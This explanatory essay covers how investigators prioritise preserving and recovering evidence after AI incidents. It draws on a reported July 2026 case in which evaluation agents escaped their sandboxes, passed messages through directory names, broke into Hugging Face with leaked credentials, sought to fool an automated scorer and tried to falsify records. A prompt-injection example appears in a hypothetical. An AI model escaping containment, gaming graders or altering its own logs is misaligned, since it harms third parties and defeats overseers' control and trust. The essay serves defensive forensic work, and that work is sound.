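# Prioritising the preservation and recovery of evidence after an AI incident

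## Evidence after an AI incident and why investigators must choose

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted outside its authorised limits in a way that could have caused harm. Investigators work from artefacts, which are records, files, copies of models and physical parts that may serve as evidence. There are usually more artefacts than anyone can keep, and far more than anyone can read, so investigators must decide what to secure, in what order, and which losses to accept.

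The best-documented case dates from July 2026. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was measuring the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent (a model that works through a task by itself using software tools) ran in its own sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents got out through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that they could all reach. Agents used it as a message board by creating directories whose names were the messages, and some exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. There, these agents found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 server processes and downloaded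 four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but did not name the system's owner. On 19 July, an alarm at OpenAI flagged unusual activity inside its research network, which nobody yet connected with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. The two companies had been investigating the same intruder. OpenAI then gave access to two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents sent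 over 70,000 messages and files through the board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

### What an investigator can draw on

An AI investigation has roughly eight kinds of artefact to work with.

- Transcripts record single agent runs, with inputs, outputs, tool calls and sometimes the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. They can show what an agent did and what reasons it wrote down.
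- Scaffold and infrastructure logs come from the software around the model, which gives it prompts, tools, memory and permissions, and from the servers and networks underneath. They offer a check on the transcripts, which some of the July agents tried to falsify.
- Third parties such as victims, cloud providers and data brokers hold records that can show the effects of an agent's actions outside the developer's systems.
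- Container and machine state means the files, memory and running processes of the disposable software environment in which an agent ran, and of its host. It can show what the agent had installed or altered at a given moment.
- Checkpoints are saved copies of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. With one, investigators can run the model again and see whether it repeats the behaviour.
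- Training data and test environments can show where a habit came from, or whether the task itself provoked it.
- Hardware (chips, disks, network equipment) can show which machine did the work and whether it failed or somebody tampered with it.
- People's memories can supply the reasons for decisions that nobody wrote down.

These kinds of evidence are poor substitutes for one another. The two August reports, for instance, differ on why the agents targeted Hugging Face. OpenAI describes agents that wanted to find the solutions to their tasks online. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, since many already believed their tasks were impossible. An investigator with only the server logs would have to guess, because an agent might download a private benchmark archive for either reason. Only the agent's reasoning and its messages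 to other agents would show which reason it had.

### Preservation and recovery

Preservation means protecting an existing artefact against loss or change. Recovery means finding, restoring or reconstructing an artefact that is missing, damaged or inaccessible. These are separate decisions because they require different amounts of work and have different deadlines. Copying a log or suspending a deletion job usually takes little effort, but it has to happen before the log is gone. Recovery and analysis may take weeks of skilled work, but they can often wait a month if someone has kept the material they start from. Deleting a useful file is also a worse mistake than keeping a useless one, because it may leave a question permanently unanswerable rather than just waste some disk space.

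Preserved evidence quickly proved useful in OpenAI's response on 19 and 20 July. When responders removed the agents' files from the outside storage account, they kept copies. Those copies contained credentials that revealed a link to Hugging Face, which the alert that started the work had given no sign of.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's account of how it reconstructed the attack. The company recovered about 17,600 actions from logs on a code sandbox that the agents had used, then matched them against its own platform logs. The agents had split up and encrypted many of their payloads, and Hugging Face used openly available language models to decipher most of them. Willison (2026) dates the resulting timeline to 28 July, twelve days after the first disclosure. Apart from keeping the logs, little of this recovery work had to happen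 on the first day.

*FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of artefacts sorted by the stage of an AI system's life that produces them, makes a similar distinction between obtaining an artefact and understanding it. For each pairing of artefact and investigative question, it assesses whether existing methods are enough to do each. None of the sample cases needed a new way to obtain an artefact, but there were gaps in analysis. Established techniques can reconstruct an AI system's actions from outputs and logs, but working out a model's intended purpose and capabilities from its weights and checkpoints requires new ones. Staeves and colleagues infer that artefacts beyond current techniques are probably worth less to an ongoing investigation. That seems right as advice on what to analyse now, but it would be bad advice on what to keep, because methods improve and deleted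 checkpoints can't be recovered.

Preserving evidence is usually urgent and cheap, and analysis can usually wait, but there are exceptions. Freezing a running cluster takes it out of service, which can be very expensive, and analysis can wait only if the danger has passed. OpenAI recounts that on 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were already using Artifactory as a message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after agent activity had caused an Artifactory outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, and put fixes in place. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet and had built a new board. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped what the board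 meant, and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Responders had preserved the storage, but the people who could have kept the evaluations switched off did not yet understand its significance.

### What runs short

Staff time is the obvious constraint. The METR and Redwood team had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, one person reading at ordinary speed would need about 65,000 hours, or more than thirty working years, to read them all.

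So the team had AI agents do most of the reading, which saved staff time but required a lot of computing. METR estimates the cost at roughly $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided for free. OpenAI also raised the team's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Using agents was faster but less reliable, because they made errors that the team missed for some time, and METR expects that others remain. Storage costs less per item than analysis, but there can be a great many items to store, as OpenAI's own retrospective review covered millions of model runs.

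Holding a machine for examination burdens people outside the investigation, who cannot use it for other work. The team that wants it back may also be the team whose help the investigators need.

Holding evidence also creates risks. The July agents had collected working credentials and rows from private datasets, so each extra copy of their files increases the chance of a leak. Some of the material is dangerous in itself. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material and forging code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache, and used them to regain administrator access. Investigators should therefore isolate such evidence as well as copy it. The same reasoning applies to the weights of the model that did the damage, which OpenAI locked away.

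### What the investigation is for

Investigations of AI incidents have at least three aims: stopping the harm, finding its causes, and assigning liability. The artefacts that deserve resources for preservation and recovery depend on the aim.

The alert of 27 June and the advice that followed it were nearly useless to a responder on 20 July. Responders then needed a list of live accounts and running workloads, and they used one to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and to disable 311 repositories that agents were using for messages. For someone looking for causes, the June alert helps date the behaviour but doesn't explain it. In court, it could be among the most important records in the case. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November and, as Grande reports in *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (2026), alleges that the hack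 was "entirely foreseeable". An argument about foreseeability depends largely on what people knew and when, so staff messages and alert histories may matter more than model weights. By 4 August, fifteen state attorneys general had already told the company to preserve all its records of the breach, according to Stan (2026) in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*.

An inquiry into causes needs the most evidence. The requirements METR set out in late July include the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and automated searches through the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For a still more thorough inquiry, METR would add ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes.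 METR's investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this, because the agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training and the team couldn't query the research model that did most of the damage. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* complained that the team was much too small and the scope much too narrow. That criticism is fair for an inquiry into causes, but six days was enough to establish a good deal about what the agents did and the reasons they gave for it.

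Aims also change during an investigation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the incident mainly as a security problem and later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. A security team could do much of its work with network logs, account records and malicious files, but investigating the models' strategies required chains of thought and training records. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity to test its new monitors, which in the replay raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped the sandbox. Such changes are a reason to preserve more evidence than the first aim seems to require, at least where the extra material is cheap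 to keep.

### Who can reach what

An investigator can prioritise only the evidence they can obtain. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) bases its whole scheme on this point, defining three levels of access by the artefacts a party can obtain, whatever the party's official role. In its invented example, three parties investigate an AI assistant at a financial advisory firm that started steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually made an unauthorised transaction.

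| Access | Within reach | Typical investigator | Finding in the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, checkpoints, training data and settings, as well as logs | The model's developer | Links the behaviour to poisoned training examples (high confidence) |
| Grey-box | Logs, prompts, tool-call records, stored documents and configuration, but no weights or training data | A firm that deploys another company's model | Shows that a corrupted document alone does not reproduce the behaviour (medium confidence) |
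| Black-box | Inputs, outputs and timing | A regulator or outside response team | Shows a harmful pattern, but cannot tell whether the model or its inputs caused it (low confidence) |

Schneider and Breitinger had already applied these terms to knowledge of a single neural network in *Towards AI Forensics* (2020). Grey-box access there meant a coarse understanding of the network's layers and some ability to read its memory. Dehghantanha and Homayoun widen it to include the records of a deployed system, which fits agents better because much of what an agent does leaves traces outside the model.

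Access affects preservation as well as analysis. A developer can copy the weights and later prove that the copy is unaltered. The regulator in the invented case can save only transcripts and the version label that the provider reports, and then learns that the provider has already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an observed behaviour to the exact model version and configuration. They also point out that the party first harmed by an incident often has the least access to the evidence that best explains it.

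The July incident fits the scheme only loosely. OpenAI had white-box access. Hugging Face had no access to the model, yet it held thousands of recorded actions, far more than the black-box row allows. METR could read the agents' raw reasoning but had neither the main model nor direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. Dehghantanha and Homayoun allow for such mixtures by calling their levels idealised. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated their workflow across a body of real investigations. The Associated Press describes a cleaner black-box case in *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Transluce, an outside research lab, found failed attempts to hack a Canadian government website. The attempts resembled activity it had already attributed to OpenAI's agents, but it couldn't confidently link them to the company.

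A comparison of records broke the deadlock in July. OpenAI had files full of credentials and Hugging Face had a list of stolen ones, but neither company had identified the connection from its own material. Outsiders can also gain access by agreement. In November, according to Inc. Russia, OpenAI announced a pilot that will give METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and one other organisation access to intermediate models, training data and source code. OpenAI may withhold material on security or intellectual-property grounds, and Apollo Research may study only models and training periods agreed in advance.

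## Diagnostic value and how to measure it

Of the artefacts investigators can obtain, the most useful are usually those that help distinguish between possible explanations of the incident. An artefact's diagnostic value is how much investigators can expect it to improve their choice among these explanations. To judge this, they need a list of possible explanations and an estimate of what the artefact would contain if each were true.

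### Evidence that fits every explanation

In the chapter "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) writes that most intelligence analysts pick the answer that looks most likely, check that the evidence supports it, and stop. But most of the same evidence usually supports the other answers too. He gives the example of a high temperature, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause a fever.

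Heuer's remedy is a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst works along each row, asking how well the item fits each hypothesis, and moves items that fit them all equally to a separate list. Then the analyst works down the columns and tries to disprove each hypothesis. For now, the analyst favours the one with the least evidence against it, even if its rivals have more evidence in their favour. Finally, the analyst rechecks the few items that most affected the result and asks what would change if they were wrong or misleading.

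Suppose an AI agent working for a company deletes a customer's database, and somebody has a vivid screen recording of the tables vanishing, followed by the agent's long apology. The recording doesn't help find the cause, because the agent would have issued the same command, and probably given much the same apology, whether a web page had tricked it, its training had made it reckless, or a faulty permission had let it touch the wrong system. The recording might still help prove when the deletion happened, which is a different question with different competing answers.

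Missing evidence can also be diagnostic. Heuer tells analysts to ask, for each hypothesis, what they should be seeing if it were true but aren't. If the software around the agent should have asked a human to confirm any deletion, and its log contains no such request, the missing request points towards a fault in that software.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, half of whom had a half-day's training in it. The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 pieces of evidence and the size of each tribe. Training made analysts more likely to consider how diagnostic the evidence was (20 of the 25 trained analysts did, against 8 of the 25 others). But only 3 trained analysts used the sizes of the tribes, against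 13 untrained ones, and both groups did about equally badly at picking the likeliest tribe (9 of 25 and 8 of 24). The likeliest tribe wasn't the largest, so to find it an analyst had to combine the evidence with the starting probabilities given by the tribes' sizes, which are left out when an analyst just counts the items against each hypothesis.

### Likelihood ratios

Heuer does allow analysts to replace the pluses and minuses in the table with probabilities. For each cell, they ask how probable the item would be if the hypothesis were true. Dividing the answer for one hypothesis by the answer for another gives the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a finding is under one explanation than under another. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

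odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability of one explanation divided by the probability of the other. If two explanations start out equally probable and a finding is 18 times as probable under one as under the other, the likelihood ratio is 18 and the odds become 18 to 1. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, which is why the recording of the deletion doesn't help distinguish the explanations. A search that finds nothing also has a likelihood ratio, and analysts used the results of unsuccessful searches in this way to decide where to look next for the wreck of Air France Flight 447.

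A likelihood ratio applies to a particular finding, though, and investigators have to decide what to preserve before they know what they'll find. They therefore need to average over all the results an artefact might give, weighting each by its probability.

### The deleted database

The investigators of the hypothetical deletion might have three candidate causes and assign each a prior, which is the probability they give it before examining any evidence.

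- Cause A is an instruction that somebody planted in a web page the agent read (prior 0.5). Security researchers call this prompt injection.
- Cause B is a disposition that the model acquired in training (prior 0.3).
- Cause C is a fault in the scaffold or in the agent's permissions (prior 0.2).

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a similar way of generating hypotheses. It looks for system factors, such as training data and scaffolding; contextual factors, such as planted instructions and excessive access to tools; and cognitive errors, in which the agent misreads the situation or decides badly. It then links each possible cause to the information that would test it. Under this scheme, A is contextual and B is a system factor, while C could be either. The paper also treats an incident as a chain of causes, so a planted instruction may succeed only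 because the scaffold failed to filter it. The example with A, B and C assumes that exactly one of them is true. A real team would have to add "A and C together" as a hypothesis.

Three artefacts could help investigators work out why the agent deleted the database. The transcript may contain a planted instruction. Investigators could also re-run the saved checkpoint on the same task, without the suspect page and with the correct permissions, to see whether it deletes the database again. A machine image, a full copy of the state of the computer on which the agent ran, may reveal a fault.

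| Finding | Probability under A | Under B | Under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript shows a planted instruction | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Clean re-run repeats the deletion | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Machine image shows a fault | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

With no evidence at all, the best the investigators can do is name A, and they'd be right half the time.

Now suppose the investigators read the transcript. The chance that A is the cause and the transcript contains a planted instruction is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The corresponding figures for B and C are 0.015 and 0.01, so if the investigators see a planted instruction, they name A. The chance that B is the cause and the transcript contains no planted instruction is 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, compared with 0.05 for A and 0.19 for C, so if they see none, they name B. Their overall chance of being right is 0.45 + 0.285 = 0.735, which is 0.235 higher than without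 the transcript.

For the re-run, they name B if the deletion recurs (0.24) and A if it doesn't (0.45), for a total of 0.69, a rise of 0.19. For the machine image, they name C if there is a fault (0.18) and A if there isn't (0.475), for a total of 0.655, a rise of 0.155. So if all three artefacts cost the same and they could examine only one, they should choose the transcript.

### Knowledge and decisions

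The chance of naming the right cause is only one possible measure of diagnostic value. Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) offers another, for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world with no particular decision in view. It builds on Claude Shannon's entropy, which measures how uncertain someone is. Entropy is zero when one explanation is certain and greatest when all are equally probable. The expected information gain of an artefact is the entropy before anyone examines it minus the average entropy afterwards. Equivalently, as in Sandia Labs' *Learning from Experiments*, it is the average distance by which the results would move the investigators' beliefs.

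In the database example, the entropy starts at 1.49 bits (a bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin). The information gain is 0.62 bits for the transcript, 0.44 for the machine image and 0.35 for the re-run. The image now ranks above the re-run, whereas it ranked below it when measured by the chance of naming the right cause. A clean image cuts the probability of C from 0.2 to about 0.03, but the investigators would still name A. Information gain includes that reduction in uncertainty, while the chance of naming the right cause rises only when a result could change the answer.

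Which of the two measures is better depends on the decision to be made. *Changes in Utility as Information* derives each from a particular decision problem. Maximising the highest probability suits someone who must name a single cause. Minimising entropy suits someone who must publish a probability for every cause and is scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true one.

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, thought that no measure based on probabilities alone could tell a decision-maker which uncertainties matter. In a 1966 paper, reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), he pointed out that Shannon's theory assigns the same information to losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper if the two are equally probable. His alternative is the value of information, the expected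 gain from deciding after seeing a piece of evidence instead of before. He calculated it for a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or its competitors' lowest bid. The range of possible competing bids was twice as wide as the range of possible costs, yet knowing the lowest bid was worth 27 times as much as knowing the costs, because the company could then bid just below it.

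The first calculation for the database gave its value of information, with a payoff of one for naming the right cause and zero for naming a wrong one. A different decision can give different values. For example, suppose the developer only has to decide whether to withdraw the model, which is right if the cause is B and wrong otherwise. Without evidence, the developer should keep the model in service, which has a 0.7 chance of being right.

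| Artefact | Rise in chance of naming the cause | Information gain (bits) | Rise in chance of deciding rightly on withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.235 | 0.62 | 0.045 |
| Clean re-run | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Machine image | 0.155 | 0.44 | 0 |

For this decision, the re-run is easily the most valuable, and the machine image has no value on its own because the developer would keep the model whatever the image showed. Investigators therefore need to specify the decision before they can judge which artefact is most valuable.

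Howard also considered a clairvoyant who tells you the truth. No real source of evidence can be worth more than this clairvoyant. For naming the cause of the deletion, the clairvoyant is worth 0.5, and the transcript alone is worth almost half of that.

### Redundant and doubtful records

Artefacts can be worth more or less together than the sum of their separate values. In the bidding problem that Howard and Matheson reprinted, knowing both the costs and the lowest bid was worth slightly more than the sum. Two records of the same fact are usually worth less than the sum.

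Suppose the company's web proxy, a server that relays the agent's requests to the internet, also kept copies of the pages the agent read. If these copies contain a planted instruction exactly when the transcript does, the proxy log has a likelihood ratio of 1 for anyone who has read the transcript, so it adds nothing. If the two records instead go wrong independently, each with the probabilities given for the transcript, reading both raises the chance of naming the right cause from 0.735 to 0.766. That gain is about an eighth of what the transcript added, and it comes entirely from cases where one record corrects the other. Exports, dashboards and summaries generated from a single transcript don't provide even this gain, so ten that agree are no better evidence than one.

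Investigators can also calculate how much doubt about a record's integrity weakens it as evidence. If the transcript is sound, a planted instruction is 18 times as probable under A as under B (0.9 against 0.05). Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that somebody altered the transcript, and that an altered transcript shows a planted instruction half the time whatever the true cause. The probability of the finding becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 under A and 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14 under B, so the likelihood ratio falls from 18 to about 6. With a 0.5 chance of alteration it is about 2.5, and if alteration is certain it is 1.

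With that one-in-five doubt, the transcript raises the chance of naming the right cause by only 0.168, so it now ranks below the re-run, which raises it by 0.19. The proxy log, if it is sound, now adds 0.068 to what the doubtful transcript provides, more than twice what it added before. The value of keeping a second record is roughly proportional to the doubt about the first.

All this assumes that tampering is unrelated to the cause. An agent disposed to misbehave might also be more likely to edit its own record, as some of the July agents tried to do, and then signs of editing would be evidence for B. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer suggests noting beside each item how easily someone could have faked it and who had a reason to.

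### When the priors are guesses

The numbers in the database example are made up, and early in a real case nobody would have good statistics on why agents delete databases. Investigators would rely on whatever comes easily to mind, which Heuer's chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* calls the availability rule. After a month of news stories about prompt injection, cause A would feel probable for that reason alone.

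Strong evidence reduces the effect of differing priors once somebody has examined it. If an investigator with a prior of 0.1 for hypothesis A finds a planted instruction in the transcript, their probability for A rises to 0.67. For an investigator who starts at 0.5, it rises to 0.95, so both now favour A. But this doesn't help with triage, because investigators have only their priors when they choose what to examine.

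The usual response is sensitivity analysis, which means changing the doubtful numbers and seeing whether the decision changes. The table shows how much the chance of naming the right cause rises under four other sets of priors.

| Priors for A, B and C | Transcript | Clean re-run | Machine image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (original) | 0.235 | 0.19 | 0.155 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
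| One third each | 0.283 | 0.233 | 0.283 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.245 | 0.17 | 0.155 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.19 | 0.235 |

The ranking is fragile. Moving a tenth of the probability from A to C takes the machine image from last place to narrowly first. But every artefact is worth at least 0.155 in every row, so a team that can easily preserve all three should do so without debating priors. It can have that debate when deciding which to examine first. That decision also depends on the resources each examination requires and on sequence, because, as *The Value of Sequential Information* explains, an early piece of evidence has extra value in helping you decide whether to obtain the next one.

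Sensitivity analysis still involves guesswork. The probabilities of each finding under each cause are also estimates, and somebody has to choose how far to vary them. A developer might resist any range that makes a training fault probable, while its customer might insist on one. Testing can settle some of the figures. For example, investigators could plant instructions in a copy of the system and count how often the transcript captures them. The prior probability of a training disposition is much harder to estimate, and I know of no test that would measure it directly.

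### When the true cause is not on the list

The arithmetic also assumes that the list of causes is complete. The LessWrong post *Value of Information* describes this as the "small world" assumption of decision analysis, under which the model leaves nothing out. Investigators can't be sure that this holds for an incident, and Heuer warns in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* that people are rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities. If an artefact would reveal an unlisted cause, the calculation leaves that out of the artefact's value.

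In July, for instance, OpenAI at first saw the incident mainly as a security problem. A list drawn up then might have covered only stolen credentials and software flaws. The agents' written reasoning would have ranked low, even though METR later based its account of their motives on it.

Heuer advises having people with different backgrounds brainstorm the list, and rejecting a hypothesis only when there is evidence against it. A lack of evidence for it isn't enough, particularly where deception is possible, because good deception leaves little to find. Investigators can also add a cause D, "something else". Suppose they give D a prior of 0.05, reduce the other three priors to make room, and then get negative results from all three artefacts, with no planted instruction, no repeat of the deletion and no fault. The other three causes would produce that result only about 11 per cent of the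 time, assuming the findings are independent once the cause is fixed. If an unlisted cause would produce it 90 per cent of the time, the probability of D rises from 0.05 to about 0.29. Without D on the list, the same arithmetic would have pointed to B.

Discovering that the list of hypotheses is wrong helps only if investigators still have evidence to examine. The accident-investigation chapter *Primary Response* points out that analysis often reveals a need for more information, by which time the data may be gone. A sensible precaution is to set aside part of the budget for evidence that the current hypotheses give no particular reason to preserve. This can cover broad copies, such as a whole disk instead of selected files, and transcripts picked at random.

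Random samples are good at catching common behaviour that nobody thought to look for, but much worse at catching rare behaviour. Nearly three in five of the July agents joined the attack, so five transcripts chosen at random would have had about a 99 per cent chance of including an attacker. A sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including something that one agent in a hundred did, but only a 26 per cent chance if one agent in a thousand did it. The theory also does not determine the size of the reserve, because that would require the probability of a cause that nobody has yet described and an estimate of which artefacts would reveal it.

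## Perishable evidence and the order of securing it

Broad copies and random samples help only if somebody takes them before the originals disappear. Perishability is how fast an artefact disappears or changes if nobody protects it. It is separate from diagnostic value. The contents of a computer's memory can vanish in a second and might have been useless to investigators, while a decisive checkpoint may sit in an archive for years. But perishability determines how long investigators have to decide what to do with an artefact, and so which artefacts they should deal with first.

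### How evidence disappears

At least six things can destroy evidence or make it unreliable.

- Power loss. A computer's working memory keeps its contents only while it has electricity. Shutting the machine down erases the running programs, the open connections and any encryption keys that existed only there.
- Overwriting. A device with limited space records over its oldest material. The chapter *Primary Response* describes flight data recorders with loops of tape that nobody switched off after landing, so empty data replaced the record of the incident.
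- Routine deletion. Organisations delete records to save space or to protect people. CIRAS, a confidential reporting scheme for UK rail staff, destroys everything that identifies a person after the initial interview, so investigators can't go back to that person with more questions.
- Repair work. Engineers who reinstall a machine's software or replace a faulty part also remove traces of what went wrong.
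- Deliberate alteration. An intruder may edit the logs. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, warn that a compromised AI agent may do the same, and that an attacker who knows the reporting scheme may design an attack that won't show up in it.
- Fading memory. Witnesses forget, and their accounts change as they talk to colleagues and read the news.

Investigators need to know which of these threatens an artefact, because the remedy for one can cause another. Cutting the power stops a cockpit voice recorder from overwriting its recording, but it wipes a server's memory. Suspending a deletion job does not protect data on a machine that engineers are about to reinstall.

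The causes of loss also differ in timing. Overwriting and scheduled deletion usually have a deadline that somebody can work out, and delay does no harm if the team copies the evidence before then. Other losses can happen at any moment. Suppose that in each hour there is a one-in-ten chance that an automatic process will recycle an idle test machine. The machine then has a 53 per cent chance of surviving for six hours and an 8 per cent chance of surviving for a day. Every hour of delay adds to the risk of loss, and the first hour adds about twice as much as the seventh. A team with one such machine and a log due for deletion next week should copy the machine now and set a reminder to copy the log before it is deleted.

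### The order of volatility

The standard advice on sequence comes from computer security. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, a document better known as RFC 3227, advise system administrators to start with the most volatile evidence after a break-in and work towards the least volatile. They give this order for a typical system:

1. Registers and cache, the small stores inside the processor, whose contents change constantly.
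2. The routing table and ARP cache (which record how the machine reaches other machines), the process table (which lists the running programs), statistics from the core of the operating system, and memory.
3. Temporary file systems, which a machine may clear when it restarts.
4. Disk.
5. Remote logging and monitoring data about the system.
6. Physical configuration and network topology, meaning what equipment there is and how it connects.
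7. Archival media, such as backup tapes.

Several of their other rules protect the items near the top of the list. Investigators should collect evidence first and analyse it later. They shouldn't shut a machine down until they have finished collecting, because much of the evidence may be lost when the power goes off, and an attacker may have rigged the shutdown routine to destroy the rest. They should bring their own tools, since the programs on the machine may be compromised. If there are several machines, the team should work on them in parallel. When investigators aren't sure what is relevant, they should collect too much rather than too little.

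Brezinski and Killalea present the list as an example and tell investigators to establish the order for each system. This advice matters more now than it did in 2002. An unplugged disk in a locked cupboard will easily outlast a cloud log that expires in a week, although the list puts the disk before the log. The order also doesn't reflect the value of the evidence. Following it strictly would mean starting with the processor's registers, which are very hard to capture and would rarely explain why an AI agent did anything.

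### An order for AI agents

The table below adapts the list to an AI agent. The order is an inference from RFC 3227 and from how agents usually run, so investigators should check it against the system they are investigating. The last column gives the basis for each row.

| Order | Artefact | What removes or changes it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Live context (all the text the model can currently draw on), process memory and the memory of the chips running the model | The end of the run, a restart, or software that shortens a long context | Pustozerova and colleagues for the context, inference for the rest |
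| 2 | Container files, running processes and network connections | A container reset | Inference from Brezinski and Killalea |
| 3 | Shared places where agents can write, such as package caches and outside accounts | Other agents, strangers with the password, or a clean-up | Inference from the July 2026 incident |
| 4 | The agent's long-term memory and the documents it retrieves | The next edit | Pustozerova and colleagues for the need to record changes, inference for the rank |
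| 5 | Logs and stored transcripts, including those held by third parties | Scheduled deletion | Pustozerova and colleagues for the risk of expiry, inference for the rank |
| 6 | System prompt, permissions, tool versions and the exact model version in service | The next update | Inference |
| 7 | Checkpoints and training data in working storage | A clean-up to free space | Inference |
| 8 | Archived weights | Little, apart from deliberate deletion | Inference from Brezinski and Killalea |

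Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on 23 experts, consider the context even more important than the rest of the record of a run. Somebody may have slipped in an instruction that exists only before or during the run and leaves no trace afterwards. They therefore want developers to store the full context in tamper-proof form. For documents and memory, they suggest recording only the version number if the source has one and the agent can't write to it. Otherwise investigators need a full copy.

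The third row has no real counterpart in the 2002 list. In July, agents kept files in an outside account that they had entered with leaked credentials found in a public archive. Anyone else who found the credentials could presumably have changed or deleted the files. Evidence of this kind may be among the first things to secure, even when it is on a reliable disk.

Logs can expire before anyone knows there has been an incident. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attacker who corrupts an agent gradually may go unnoticed for longer. According to OpenAI, the first file that agents wrote to Artifactory, its internal package store, dates from 20 April 2026. Responders linked the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, 91 days later. If the only trace of that file had been in a log kept for 90 days, it would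 have disappeared the day before.

People's memories aren't in the table because someone else can collect them while the technical staff copy data from the machines. Brezinski and Killalea ask for notes on who was present, what they were doing, what they saw and how they reacted. An on-call engineer can write down most of this in half an hour on the first day, but probably couldn't a month later.

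### Accident sites and cockpit recorders

Transport investigators have similar priorities. *Primary Response* reproduces part of a US Army checklist for commanders who have just learned of an accident. Its first items are to secure the site and obtain witness statements, and surveying the site comes later. This order makes sense because a guard can protect most of the wreckage, but nobody can stop witnesses from forgetting. The chapter adds that organisations often take the staff involved off duty, which spares them the fear of making a second mistake and gives them time to write down what happened.

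The cockpit voice recorder needs attention just as early. It captures speech, radio calls, alarms and engine noise, which investigators use to work out what the crew knew and how they made decisions. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a rule from the US aviation regulator, explains that the recorder runs from when the aircraft powers up until the power goes or somebody cuts its circuit. Once full, it records over the oldest sound. A catastrophic crash usually cuts the power, which preserves the last two hours. Recordings are most at risk after less serious incidents, because the aircraft lands and parks with its systems on, and the recorder can replace the sound of the incident with that of an empty cockpit until somebody pulls its circuit breaker.

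### Alaska Airlines Flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737-9 as it climbed through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, according to *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States. Two days after the accident, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, announced that the voice recorder had been "completely overwritten" (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

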